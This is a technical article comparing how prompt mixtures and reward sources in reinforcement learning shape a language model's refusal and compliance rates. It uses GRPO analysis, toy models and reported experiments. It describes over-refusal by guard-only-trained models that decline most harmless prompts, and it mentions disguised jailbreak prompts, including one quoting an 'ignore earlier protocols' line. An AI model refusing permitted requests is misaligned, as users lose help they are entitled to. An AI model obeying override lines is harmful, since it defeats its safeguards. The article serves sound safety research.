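# Prompt mixture or reward source: which shapes a language model's safety behavior more

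## Prompt mixtures, reward sources and the measurement of safety behavior

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with a violent crime, while still answering harmless ones. Two choices shape this training: the prompt mixture, which is the set of requests the model practises on and the share of each kind, and the reward source, which is whatever scores the model's answers. Either can take months of work, so a team with limited time may have to choose between gathering better prompts and building a better scorer. That team would benefit from knowing which choice changes refusal and compliance rates more, but this is hard to determine because few studies vary both in the same setup.

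### One training step

Both choices are easiest to see in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores given to its own answers. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar et al., 2025) gives a complete recipe for training a small model of 1.5 billion parameters. At each step, the training program draws 32 prompts from a pool of 2,000. Suppose one is "How do I bully my boss?" The model writes eight answers to it, and a scorer gives each answer a number between 0 and 1. The learning algorithm, GRPO, compares the eight scores and adjusts the model to make answers like the better ones more probable and answers like the worse ones less probable. A penalty for drifting away from the starting model limits the adjustment.

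The prompt mixture determines which requests the model gets feedback on during training, and the reward source determines what that feedback is. In principle, a developer can change either without changing the rest of the training loop. If the mixture contains no disguised requests, even a team with an excellent scorer has to hope that training on plain requests carries over to disguised ones. A scorer that gives higher scores to polite refusals will produce a model that politely refuses, even if the mixture includes every kind of request.

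Some of the relevant experiments use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which has no scorer. The model imitates existing answers, and those answers guide its training as the reward does in reinforcement learning. These experiments can test the effect of the prompt mixture, because a researcher can vary the prompts while keeping the method of writing answers fixed, but they cannot compare reward sources.

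### What goes into a prompt mixture

A harmful prompt openly asks for something the model should withhold, such as a list of all undercover operatives working in foreign countries. An adversarial prompt disguises a harmful request. One example asks a "medical AI" to fill in a named patient's therapy records, supposedly as part of a memory recovery project. Both examples come from WildJailbreak, a public training set that *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced.

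Borderline prompts are harmless requests that look harmful. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses contrasting pairs, such as a question about killing a Python process (a running computer program) and one about killing a person. Harder cases depend more on the asker's situation than on a single word. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks about popular shoplifting methods in order to look out for them. Benign prompts are ordinary requests that don't look harmful, such as a question about the capital of France.

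Real datasets divide prompts somewhat differently. WildJailbreak classifies prompts as direct or adversarial and as harmful or harmless, so it includes a category missing from the four types above, harmless requests disguised as attacks. One example is a question in coded language about why left-handed people face bias in some fields, with a line telling the model to ignore its earlier protocols. The training set holds 50,050 direct harmful prompts, 50,050 direct harmless ones, 82,728 adversarial harmful ones and 78,706 adversarial harmless ones. Terms also vary. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) uses "adversarial" for plain harmful requests as well as disguised ones, and Kim and colleagues call borderline prompts "ambiguous".

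Prompt labels are a matter of judgment. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) had people and an automatic system sort the same training prompts by the response each deserved. People agreed with the system on 85% of the prompts it had marked for compliance and 90% of those it had marked for a firm refusal. So when a paper describes a mixture as half harmful, that proportion reflects one labeller's judgment, and another labeller would have classified a noticeable number of the prompts differently.

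### What can score an answer

A reward model is trained on preference comparisons to score answers. In the human-feedback arm of Mu and colleagues' study, annotators collected four answers to each prompt and rated them from 1 to 7, and the reward model learned to rank answers as the annotators had. The scores can therefore reflect anything the annotators favored, including qualities nobody meant to ask for.

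A rule-based reward starts from written rules. Mu and colleagues broke their policy into small statements about an answer, for example that it contains a short apology or that it judges the user. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the total reward is

R_total = R_rm + Σ w_i φ_i

where R_rm is the score from an ordinary reward model trained only for helpfulness, φ_i is mostly the estimated probability of statement i (some of the features combine several statements), and w_i is its weight. The researchers fitted the weights so that ideal answers would outrank flawed ones. The scheme leans heavily on the grader: average accuracy on the statements ran from 44% with the smallest grading model to 94% with the largest.

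A guard model is a classifier trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Kim and colleagues used OpenAI's Moderation API, which rates text from 0 to 1 for harassment, hate, violence and other categories. If every rating was below 0.1, the answer received a reward of 1. Otherwise, the reward was 1 minus the highest rating. For example, an answer about bullying the boss whose highest rating was 0.87 would receive 0.13.

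The remaining kind, a judge, is a general language model instructed to grade answers. It needs no additional training, but the wording of its instructions can affect its grades. For that reason, *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026), which used a judge to classify answers in an evaluation, ran it three times on each answer with differently worded rubrics.

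Developers can also score different types of prompts with different reward sources, which is called reward routing here. Kim and colleagues applied the moderation score only to answers to harmful prompts and sent answers to harmless and borderline prompts to a general reward model. Routing partly links the choice of prompt mixture to the choice of reward source, because a prompt's label determines which source scores its answers.

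### Two rates and four tests

Nearly every study reports two quantities in some form. The safety rate is the share of harmful or adversarial prompts on which the model gives no harmful answer, and the compliance rate is the share of harmless prompts that it answers. Papers often print the complements. The complement of safety is the attack success rate, which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write as

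ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(x_i), y)

Here x_1 to x_N are test prompts that aim at a harmful behavior y, f(x_i) is the model's answer, and the classifier c returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behavior and 0 if it does not. The complement of compliance is the over-refusal rate. Four tests supply most of the prompts:

- HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviors, 400 of them in text only, and measures safety, usually under attack.
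- The WildJailbreak evaluation set has 2,000 adversarial harmful prompts and 250 adversarial harmless ones, so it gives both rates on disguised requests.
- XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, with 200 harmful prompts as contrasts.
- OR-Bench has 80,000 machine-written borderline prompts, a hard subset of about 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts as a check on models that answer everything.

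Neither the refusal rate on harmful prompts nor the refusal rate on harmless ones means much alone. Röttger and colleagues point out that a model that refuses every prompt would be perfectly harmless but useless, while one that complies with every prompt would get a perfect score on their harmless set. In an early run on human safety data, Mu and colleagues trained a model that scored perfectly on safety but refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation.

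Some papers combine the safety and compliance rates into an F1 score, their harmonic mean. A model that refuses everything scores zero, but the F1 score doesn't show whether a model errs more by giving unsafe answers or by refusing harmless requests. A model with 95% safety and 85% compliance gets 89.7, as does one with 85% safety and 95% compliance.

Safety and compliance rates depend heavily on how they are defined. If a safety rate counts every answer without disallowed content as safe, nonsense counts as safe too. Kim and colleagues give the example of a model that replies to a question about Molotov cocktails by remarking that cocktails are sweet. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2 with its original system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) refused 38% of their harmless prompts outright and another 21.6% in part. Its compliance rate is 62% if partial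 refusals count as compliance and about 40% if they count as refusals.

Comparisons between papers are even less reliable. Mazeika and colleagues showed that the maximum answer length a tester sets can change the attack success rate by up to 30%, at least under the older method of searching answers for set phrases. They therefore fixed the length at 512 tokens (word fragments). Tests also become less informative as models improve. Cui and colleagues reported that Llama-3-70b already handled nearly all of XSTest's harmless prompts properly, and when a model does that well, a better mixture or scorer can't raise its score much.

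### The trade-off curve

The trade-off between safety and compliance can be plotted on a graph, with safety on the horizontal axis and compliance on the vertical one. A model that refuses everything sits at the bottom right, a model that answers everything sits at the top left, and the ideal is the top right corner. To draw a trade-off curve, researchers train the same model several times and vary one choice. Kim and colleagues, for example, set the harmful share of their prompts at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Each run gives a point, and the line through the points is the curve for that setup.

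A model that refuses more harmful requests usually refuses more harmless ones too. Cui and colleagues found a similar pattern across 32 finished models, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between rejecting toxic prompts and rejecting harmless ones. Those models came from different developers, so the correlation alone does not show how far a single model can avoid the trade-off.

A training change can move a model along its curve, which buys one rate with the other, or it can shift the whole curve toward the corner, so that more safety is available at the same compliance. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, puts numbers on the difference. Let H be the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses and F the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. As Gupta and Tanwisuth set it out,

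d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The first quantity, d′, measures how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests. The second, c, measures reluctance to refuse, so a lower value means a model that refuses more.

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.56 and a c of 0. Its developers want it to refuse 97.5% of harmful prompts. If they only make it more willing to refuse, d′ stays the same and the model will refuse about 27% of harmless prompts. To reach 97.5% while keeping false refusals at 10%, they have to raise d′ to about 3.24. These figures assume normal distributions of equal variance for the two kinds of prompt, which may not hold for real models, but they show roughly how much false refusals rise when a model refuses the last few percent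 of harmful prompts without an increase in d′.

There is some evidence that the threshold (c) and discrimination (d′) can change separately in real systems. Gupta and Tanwisuth varied the system prompts of 13 models, which mostly moved the threshold and had smaller and less consistent effects on discrimination. System prompts involve no training, however. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) changed the models' weights, but they studied when a model should endorse an action, not refusal. One form of training moved the threshold without significantly changing discrimination, while training on correct labels raised discrimination and also moved the threshold.

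Many experiments on prompt mixtures and reward sources report only one model per condition. Comparing two such models can establish an improvement if one is both safer and more compliant. If one is safer and the other more compliant, they could lie on the same trade-off curve or on different ones, and distinguishing these cases would require more runs.

### Three meanings of "matters more"

The question can be understood in three ways. The simplest is which choice changes the rates more. The answer depends on the options compared, which have to be ones a developer might really adopt. Training on only harmful prompts, for example, can wreck compliance, but few teams would ship the result. The second is which choice shifts the trade-off curve further, ignoring changes that only exchange safety for compliance. The third is which choice produces the larger gain per unit of effort. OpenAI's *Improving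 Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* argues for the company's own method partly on this ground, saying that human feedback goes out of date when a safety policy changes, whereas developers can edit rules quickly.

The answer can depend on how the effect is measured. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model starts at 80% safety and 95% compliance. A larger share of harmful prompts moves it to 95% and 80%, while a new reward source applied to the original prompts moves it to 88% and 95%. The mixture change has the larger effect on the rates, moving each by 15 points, but it leaves d′, which measures how well the model distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts, unchanged at about 2.5. The new reward source raises d′ to about 2.8. If the mixture took an afternoon to change and the reward source took three months to build, which was the better use of effort depends on what was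 wrong with the original model. The mixture change may be enough for a team whose model was too permissive, but a team that could not accept lower compliance would have needed the new reward source.

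## What the training objective predicts

The usual objective for reinforcement learning on language models represents the prompt mixture and the reward source separately. We can use it to derive when the two should have similar effects and when one of them should stop mattering, then compare the experiments with these predictions.

### The objective

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as an average over training prompts of the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Grouping the prompts by type gives

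J(π) = Σ_k s_k · E_{x in k} [ E_{y~π}[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ]

The index k labels the prompt types, such as harmful or borderline, and s_k is the share of type k. The policy π gives the model's probabilities for answers y to a prompt x, r(x, y) is the score, and π_ref is the starting model. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the trained model's answer probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that movement. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model close to the kinds of answers for which the reward model is accurate and preserves some variety in the model's output.

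The prompt mixture affects the objective through the share of each prompt type and the particular prompts within it, and the reward source affects it through r. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a second set of prompts, those in the preference data used to train the reward model. These prompts affect r but aren't part of the mixture used to train the language model.

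### The best policy for one prompt

For a single prompt, a short calculation finds the policy that maximizes reward minus penalty. *Learning When to Think* (2026) does it with a multiplier λ that keeps the probabilities summing to 1. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero gives

r(x, y) − β[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) + 1] + λ = 0

and solving for π gives

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

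where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. The best policy is therefore the starting policy with each answer reweighted by the exponential of its score. The result is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution in physics and to control theory of the 2000s.

The formula is simpler when the model has only two possible answers, refusing and complying. If refusing scores Δ higher than complying, training multiplies the odds of refusal by exp(Δ/β). With Δ = 1 and β = 0.5, the factor is about 7.4, so a model that began by refusing half the time ends at 88%. With Δ = 0, it stays at 50%. Only the difference between the two scores matters. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged. A scorer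 can therefore raise or lower all its scores for a class of prompts by the same amount without affecting how the model should answer them.

The formula doesn't include each prompt type's share of the mixture. The proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that the full objective is an average of separate problems, one per prompt, so a policy that solves each of them also maximizes the average. The weights in the average don't affect the solution as long as none of them is zero. A model able to treat every prompt separately would therefore end at the same refusal rates whether harmful prompts made up 10% or 90% of the mixture. If the mixture left out a type of prompt, the objective would not constrain the model's responses to it. For this idealized model, the mixture determines only which prompts get any training, and the reward source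 and the starting model determine the rest.

### When prompts share parameters

Real models answer all prompts with the same parameters, so an update that makes refusal likelier on one prompt usually makes it likelier on similar ones. Let R_k be the average reward on type k and D_k the average drift. The direction in which training moves the parameters is then

∇J = Σ_k s_k (∇R_k − β ∇D_k)

Without the penalty, β is zero and each share only multiplies its reward. A developer who wants more refusals from a pool of 200 harmful and 800 harmless prompts could add another 200 harmful prompts of the same kind or double every score on the original 200. In expectation, both changes move the model in exactly the same direction. Adding prompts makes the step one sixth shorter than doubling the scores does, which a slightly higher learning rate would correct. Asking whether the prompt mixture or the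 reward matters more therefore makes no sense in this limit, because a developer can undo a change to either one by adjusting the other.

Doubling the reward on harmful prompts is equivalent to doubling their share only on average, because each step uses a sample of prompts. Kim and colleagues use 32 prompts per step, so if 10% of prompts are harmful, a typical step includes about three of them, and about one step in thirty includes none. Doubling the reward gives more weight to those same three prompts, including their noise, while doubling the share adds about three different ones.

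The drift penalty is a more fundamental reason that increasing a prompt type's share is not equivalent to increasing its reward. A larger share multiplies both the reward and the penalty for that type, whereas a larger reward leaves the weight of the penalty unchanged. The difference is greatest in the model that can treat prompts separately, where doubling the number of harmful prompts leaves the refusal rate on them at 88%, while doubling the reward difference raises the multiplier from e² to e⁴ and the refusal rate to 98%.

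How much this matters in practice depends on β, and recent recipes set it low. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, used 0.04, and Kim and colleagues used 0.001. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, drops the penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) also drops it, arguing that a rule that checks math answers stays accurate however far the model drifts, while a learned reward model may not. That argument applies poorly to safety training, where the scorer is nearly always a learned model.

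When β is very small, the optimal policy is also a poor predictor of how the trained model will behave. At β = 0.001, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds of refusal by e¹⁰⁰⁰, so the optimum is certain refusal or certain compliance. Kim and colleagues trained for three passes over their prompt pool, about 190 steps, which is probably too short to get close to that optimum. The model's final behavior then depends largely on how strongly each prompt type influenced the shared parameters during training, which is directly affected by its share of the prompts.

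### A toy case

The following case is an invented illustration, with figures chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A model cannot tell harmful prompts from borderline ones, and it refuses both with the same probability q, which starts at 0.5. The harmful share is h and the rest are borderline. On a harmful prompt, refusing earns 1 more than complying. On a borderline prompt, complying earns b more than refusing. The objective is

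J(q) = h·q + (1 − h)·b·(1 − q) − β · KL(q ‖ 0.5)

Setting its derivative to zero gives

logit q = [h − (1 − h)b] / β

where logit q is the logarithm of the odds, log(q/(1 − q)). With β = 0.5, the refusal rates are:

| Harmful share | Scorer rewards compliance equally (b = 1) | Scorer sees only harm (b = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 0.86 |

When the scorer rewards both refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, raising the harmful share of the mixture from 10% to 90% increases the refusal rate by 66 percentage points, and the final rate can be above or below the starting model's. When the scorer considers only harm, the same change moves the refusal rate by 31 points and never takes it below 0.5. Adding borderline or benign prompts weakens the push toward refusal but cannot reverse it, because the scorer gives answers and refusals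 to those prompts the same reward. A developer who tried to fix over-refusal by adding harmless prompts, without changing this scorer, would bring the refusal rate closer to the starting model's but not below it.

The scorer's effect depends in turn on the mixture. When 10% of the prompts are harmful, replacing the two-sided scorer with the one-sided one raises refusals by 38 points, but when 90% are harmful, it raises them by only 3. The same swap could therefore seem unimportant on a mostly harmful mixture and decisive on a mostly harmless one.

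Some scorers fall between the two columns because they reward compliance weakly, and a change in the mixture can compensate for this. Refusals rise above the starting rate when the harmful share h is greater than b/(1 + b). This balance point is 50% when b is 1 and 20% when b is 0.25, so cutting the harmful share from half to a fifth makes up for the weaker reward. When b is 0, the balance point is also zero, so refusals rise under any mixture that contains harmful prompts.

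In the toy case, the drift penalty makes share and reward only approximately equivalent. With b = 1 and a harmful share of 20%, the model refuses 23% of the time. Doubling the number of harmful prompts raises their share to a third and the refusal rate to 34%. Doubling the reward for refusing them instead raises the refusal rate to 31%.

Since this model refuses both kinds of prompt equally often, its discrimination d′ is zero, and changing the prompt mixture or the scorer can only move it along the trade-off curve. For a model that separates the two kinds perfectly, the scorer changes the curve itself and the mixture has no effect. Such a model would refuse 88% of harmful prompts with either scorer. It would refuse 12% of borderline prompts with the two-sided scorer, for a d′ of about 2.4, and 50% with the one-sided scorer, for a d′ of about 1.2.

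Actual models fall between these extremes, and where they fall depends on the prompts. The theory suggests that each prompt type's share of the mixture should matter most among prompts the model confuses, such as disguised attacks and harmless requests written in the same style, and least among prompts it already tells apart. It also suggests that these shares should matter less as models get better at recognizing harmful intent, provided that every type remains present. In the toy case, the model never gets better at telling prompts apart, but real training can improve this ability if the mixture contains both kinds of prompt and the scorer treats them differently.

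### What GRPO does to the size of a reward

The objective so far takes scores at face value, and GRPO does not. Within each prompt's group of G answers, the algorithm turns each score r_i into an advantage, the number that sets how strongly the update favors that answer:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

The mean and standard deviation come from that prompt's group alone. If six of eight answers to a harmful prompt are refusals scoring 1 and two are harmful answers scoring 0, the refusals get an advantage of 0.58 and the harmful answers get −1.73. The advantages would be the same if refusals scored 10 or 0.1, because the mean and standard deviation scale with the scores.

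Multiplying all the rewards on one type of prompt therefore has no effect under GRPO, apart from that of a tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator, while multiplying the number of such prompts still does. The drift penalty doesn't restore the lost scale, because DeepSeekMath adds it to the training loss separately, after the normalization. The relative weight of each prompt type thus depends on its share of the mixture, without the contribution that reward size would otherwise make. In the toy case, scorers with b = 0.25 and b = 1 would produce the same updates, and both would have a balance point at a harmful share of 50%. The scorer still determines how answers rank and how far apart they are relative to the others in the group.

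The normalization is useful for reward routing because it puts a moderation score for harmful prompts and a helpfulness score for harmless ones, which can have different ranges, on a common scale. But it also means that a developer who wants safety violations to count three times as much cannot achieve this by tripling the safety reward on harmful prompts.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much different prompts count. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* points out that very easy and very hard questions get extra weight because their scores have a small spread. It proposes Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the mean but skips the division, so the size of the rewards matters again. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the difference for pass-or-fail scores. In their simplest case, with large groups, a prompt on which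 a share p of the answers pass contributes √(p(1 − p)) to the update under GRPO and p(1 − p) under Dr. GRPO. A harmful prompt the model already refuses 95% of the time would therefore contribute 44% as much as an evenly split prompt under GRPO and 19% as much under Dr. GRPO. Two teams with the same prompts and scorer would weight those prompts differently if one used GRPO and the other used Dr. GRPO.

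Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards can also magnify noise. If a reward model scores four good answers to a harmless question at 0.80 and four others at 0.82, their advantages are −1 and +1, as large as if half the answers had been refusals scoring zero. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved the quality and variety of answers when the scorer was a reward model trained on preferences, but made little difference on math problems with exact right-or-wrong scores. Safety training often combines a nearly pass-or-fail guard model on harmful prompts with a noisy reward model on harmless ones.

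Some methods combine several rewards for a single prompt, as in the rule-based scheme of Mu and colleagues, which adds rule scores to a helpfulness score. Only the overall scale of the sum disappears, so the relative weights of the rewards still matter, but not always as intended. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports that when a small model was trained on the sum of two rewards, the reward with the larger variance dominated the combined signal. A helpfulness score that varies widely between answers can therefore outweigh a safety score that varies little, regardless of how important the developer meant each to be. When one reward supplies nearly all the variance, its weight cancels out. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports such a case in agents trained with an added reward for prediction. Over a tenfold range of weights, the size of the advantages showed no trend, and training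 collapsed in every run.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a related loss of information. When GRPO sums two pass-or-fail rewards and compares two answers, one of which earned nothing, it gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether that answer earned one reward or both. Their remedy is to normalize each reward separately and then add the results, which gives 1.41 to an answer that earned both. This method beat standard GRPO on tool use, math and coding, but they did not test it on refusals. They also found that when one goal is much easier than another, models tend to pursue the easy one even if the developer gives it a smaller weight. Counting the easy reward only when the answer had met a threshold on the hard one worked better. A blanket refusal is an easy way to satisfy a safety reward, so a safety team using summed rewards could plausibly meet the same problem, though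 this extrapolates from other tasks.

### Groups with identical scores

If all the answers in a group receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. *DAPO* describes how this happens more often as the model improves, because there are more prompts where all its answers are right, so fewer prompts in each batch contribute. Its solution, dynamic sampling, discards groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong and draws new prompts until the batch is full. Adding this step to the other changes raised accuracy on a math competition test from 42% to 50%.

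Bay and Yearick give the probability that a group falls silent, as they put it:

P(silent) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

Based on an 8-billion-parameter model's actual success rates on a large set of math problems, 44% of the prompts would give no signal at a group size of eight. The formula also applies to refusals under a pass-or-fail scorer. If the model refuses a plain harmful prompt 95% of the time, all eight scores will be identical in 66% of cases. This happens less than 1% of the time for a disguised prompt that the model refuses half the time. If a developer mixes the two kinds equally, plain requests make up only about a quarter of the groups that give a signal.

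The reward source affects which groups give no reward gradient, and so changes the effective prompt mixture. A scorer that checks only for harmful content gives full marks to both a normal answer about the capital of France and a refusal. Groups like this give no reward gradient, so if half the prompts in a mixture are benign, the reward trains the model only on the harmful half. The benign prompts still have some effect through the drift penalty, which pulls the model's answers to them back toward the starting model's. With DAPO's filtering and no penalty, they have no effect. In guard-only training, where a guard model is the only scorer, adding benign prompts might therefore do even less than the toy case suggests.

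Smaller details of a scorer can have similar effects. Kim and colleagues' safety reward has a harm threshold, so eight clearly safe answers to a prompt all score the same and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Without the threshold, one answer might score 0.01 and another 0.03, and normalization would magnify that difference into a full-sized preference between two harmless answers. Kim and colleagues chose the threshold to give the model more freedom to explore, but it also changes how much weight easy harmful prompts have late in training.

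*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that filtering out silent groups, in which every answer gets the same score, steers training toward prompts of middling difficulty, since the hardest prompts rarely produce a success and the easiest rarely produce a failure. In safety training, the hardest prompts would include harmful requests, disguised in new ways, that the model always answers. A pass-or-fail scorer gives all eight harmful answers zero, so the model learns nothing from them, while a graded scorer could still give the least harmful answer a higher score. A team that has collected difficult adversarial prompts may therefore get no benefit from them until it changes the scorer or the model starts to refuse some of them.

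*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that GRPO's stable policies reweight the starting model's answers nonlinearly, but not by the exponential formula derived earlier. The difference comes from the normalization. The argument about shares still holds because GRPO's objective remains an average over prompts.

### What the theory leaves out

The objective measures the model on its training prompts, but developers care mostly about other prompts. The equations represent each type of prompt only by its share of the mixture, so a thousand different harmful requests count the same as one request repeated a thousand times. The different requests should train a more robust model. Much of the value of a prompt mixture may lie in its variety, which the equations do not capture.

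Math experiments suggest when variety in training prompts matters. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on question sets ranging from 2,000 basic algebra problems to 57,000 varied ones. When the prompt format didn't suit the model and training had to repair its performance, that performance leveled off lower with narrow question sets. When the format did suit the model, the best final result came from 8,000 grade-school problems, which were much easier than the test. If safety training behaves similarly, a model that already knows how to refuse may need few examples, while one that doesn't may need broad coverage. Ivison and colleagues varied the training prompts of a 13-billion-parameter model and found that prompts closer to the test helped in math but had little or no effect on average performance across 11 benchmarks. Their stronger reward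 models also produced a clear gain in math and little elsewhere. Neither experiment was designed to measure refusals, so they are weak evidence about safety.

The theory also assumes that training can find the best answer. Under the exponential formula, a very rare answer can become nearly certain: with β = 0.05, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies its odds by almost 500 million. But the algorithm can only reinforce answers that the model writes, however highly the scorer would rate others. The ideal reply to a borderline question, one that helps with the legitimate part and declines the rest, might have a probability of 1 in 10,000. In Kim and colleagues' setup, the model writes 24 answers to each prompt over the whole run, so the chance that this reply appears for a given prompt is about a quarter of a percent.

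Even when a rare answer appears, its probability rises slowly. GRPO limits how far one update can change the probability of each token. *DAPO* shows that, in the common setting, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to at most 0.012, while one at 0.9 faces no effective limit. Established habits, including stock refusals, are therefore easier to strengthen than new ones. The starting model matters here as much as the prompts or the scorer. To keep their model's answers varied, Kim and colleagues trained it only lightly before reinforcement learning, on about 3,600 reasoning traces that did not all have to be safe. They had reason to worry about losing variety, because in an early run on harmful prompts alone the reward quickly leveled off and the answers became much shorter.

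## Experiments that change the reward and keep the prompts

In a reward swap, researchers train the same model on the same prompts with two different rewards. If the results differ by more than repeated runs of the same training do, the reward caused the difference. Few published swaps are this well controlled. Some also change the fine-tuning data, and others change several parts of the reward at once. Depending on the study, researchers may change which answers earn a high score, how finely the score separates good answers from bad ones, or only the grader.

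### Penalizing refusals

The most striking result comes from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) by Alibaba's Qwen team. Qwen3Guard is a guard model that labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe and also detects refusals. The team used it to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that can answer directly or write out its reasoning first.

The guard-only reward was 1 if Qwen3Guard labeled both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The hybrid reward also used the refusal detector and a reward model called WorldPM, which scores helpfulness. If w is WorldPM's score, the hybrid reward is

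r = min(−10, w) if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe

r = min(−5, w) if the answer is a refusal

r = w otherwise

As long as w is above −5, a refusal scores better than an unsafe answer but worse than a safe answer that gives the user something. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a harmful prompt: two unsafe ones, four refusals and two safe answers that offer lawful information, all with a w of 0. The learning algorithm, GSPO, compares scores within a group much as GRPO does. Under the guard-only reward, the refusals and the safe answers all get an advantage of 0.58, so training reinforces them equally. Under the hybrid reward, the safe answers get 1.41, the refusals 0 and the unsafe answers −1.41, so training favors the safe answers over the refusals.

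The training prompts came from the direct harmful and adversarial harmful parts of WildJailbreak. The team sampled eight answers to each prompt from the starting model and discarded prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe. This left 13,700 prompts for training with reasoning and 6,700 for training without it. The mixture contained no harmless prompts, so every refusal the hybrid reward penalized was a refusal of a harmful request.

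The team tested the models on 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts from WildJailbreak's evaluation set. It graded them with WildGuard (another guard model) and Qwen3-235B (a much larger general model) to avoid using the same system that had trained them.

| Mode and reward | Safe, by WildGuard | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, before training | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
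| Direct, guard-only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Direct, hybrid | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |
| Reasoning, before training | 59.0% | 43.8% | 6.5% |
| Reasoning, guard-only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 95.2% |
| Reasoning, hybrid | 97.4% | 83.4% | 6.2% |

The guard-only models became almost perfectly safe by refusing nearly everything. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives a single refusal rate for each model, without separating harmful prompts from benign ones. If that rate covers the whole test set, the guard-only model in direct mode refused about 2,135 of the 2,210 prompts. Even if it refused every harmful prompt, it must have refused at least 135 of the 210 benign ones, or 64%. This fits the theoretical prediction for a scorer that measures only harm.

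The hybrid models became much safer than the starting model without refusing more often. The team's headline result, a rise in safety from about 60% to over 97%, is based on WildGuard's ratings. Under Qwen3-235B's stricter ratings, safety rose by about 40 points, to between 83% and 87%. The hybrid models scored 13 to 16 points below the guard-only models on Qwen3-235B's ratings, but only 2 or 3 points below them on WildGuard's. Graders have more room to disagree about a partial answer to a harmful request than about a refusal, which is easy to recognize as safe.

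Unlike the guard-only reward, the hybrid reward includes a refusal penalty and a helpfulness score. It may also be more lenient. The guard-only reward treats "controversial" text as a failure, while the hybrid reward penalizes "unsafe" text, and the team doesn't specify whether that includes controversial text. The gap of about 90 points in refusal rates is also between a usable reward and one that few developers would adopt for a finished product.

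### Rewarding helpful answers

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested a helpfulness score separately from a refusal penalty. Jev is a commercial judge that returns only the probability that a statement about an answer is true. The researchers used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. Their pool of 12,000 prompts was 40% harmful, 30% borderline and 30% general instructions.

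In the basic version, the reward on a harmful prompt was 1 minus the probability that the answer was harmful. On borderline and general prompts, it was 1 minus the probability that the answer was a refusal. The helpfulness variant changed only the reward on borderline and general prompts, to

r = E[h]/4 − p_refusal

where E[h] is Jev's expected helpfulness rating on a scale from 0 to 4 and p_refusal is the probability that the answer is a refusal. The prompt pool and the reward on harmful prompts stayed the same, which makes this an unusually clean swap.

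Lee and colleagues trained each version twice with different random seeds, which determine the order of the prompts and the randomness in the model's answers. The table gives the results of both runs after 300 training steps. The win rate is how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's on the 805 ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval.

| Model and reward | HarmBench attack success | Refusals on hard OR-Bench prompts | AlpacaEval win rate |
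|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 28.7% | 28.7% | 50% |
| Llama, Jev's probability | 4.0% / 15.3% | 25.6% / 15.7% | 22.7% / 34.1% |
| Llama, probability and helpfulness | 1.7% / 3.3% | 42.8% / 22.9% | 59.4% / 53.2% |
| Llama, Jev's verdict as 0 or 1 | 16.3% / 16.7% | 9.0% / 24.0% | 27.5% / 33.9% |
| Llama, GPT-4o mini's verdict as 0 or 1 | 6.0% / 7.7% | 29.7% / 31.5% | 25.3% / 33.1% |
| Llama, Jev with GPT-4o mini for unsure cases | 2.3% / 9.7% | 49.7% / 39.3% | 17.0% / 26.2% |
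| Llama, WildGuard's probability | 4.0% / 6.3% | 59.1% / 19.6% | 40.3% / 45.2% |
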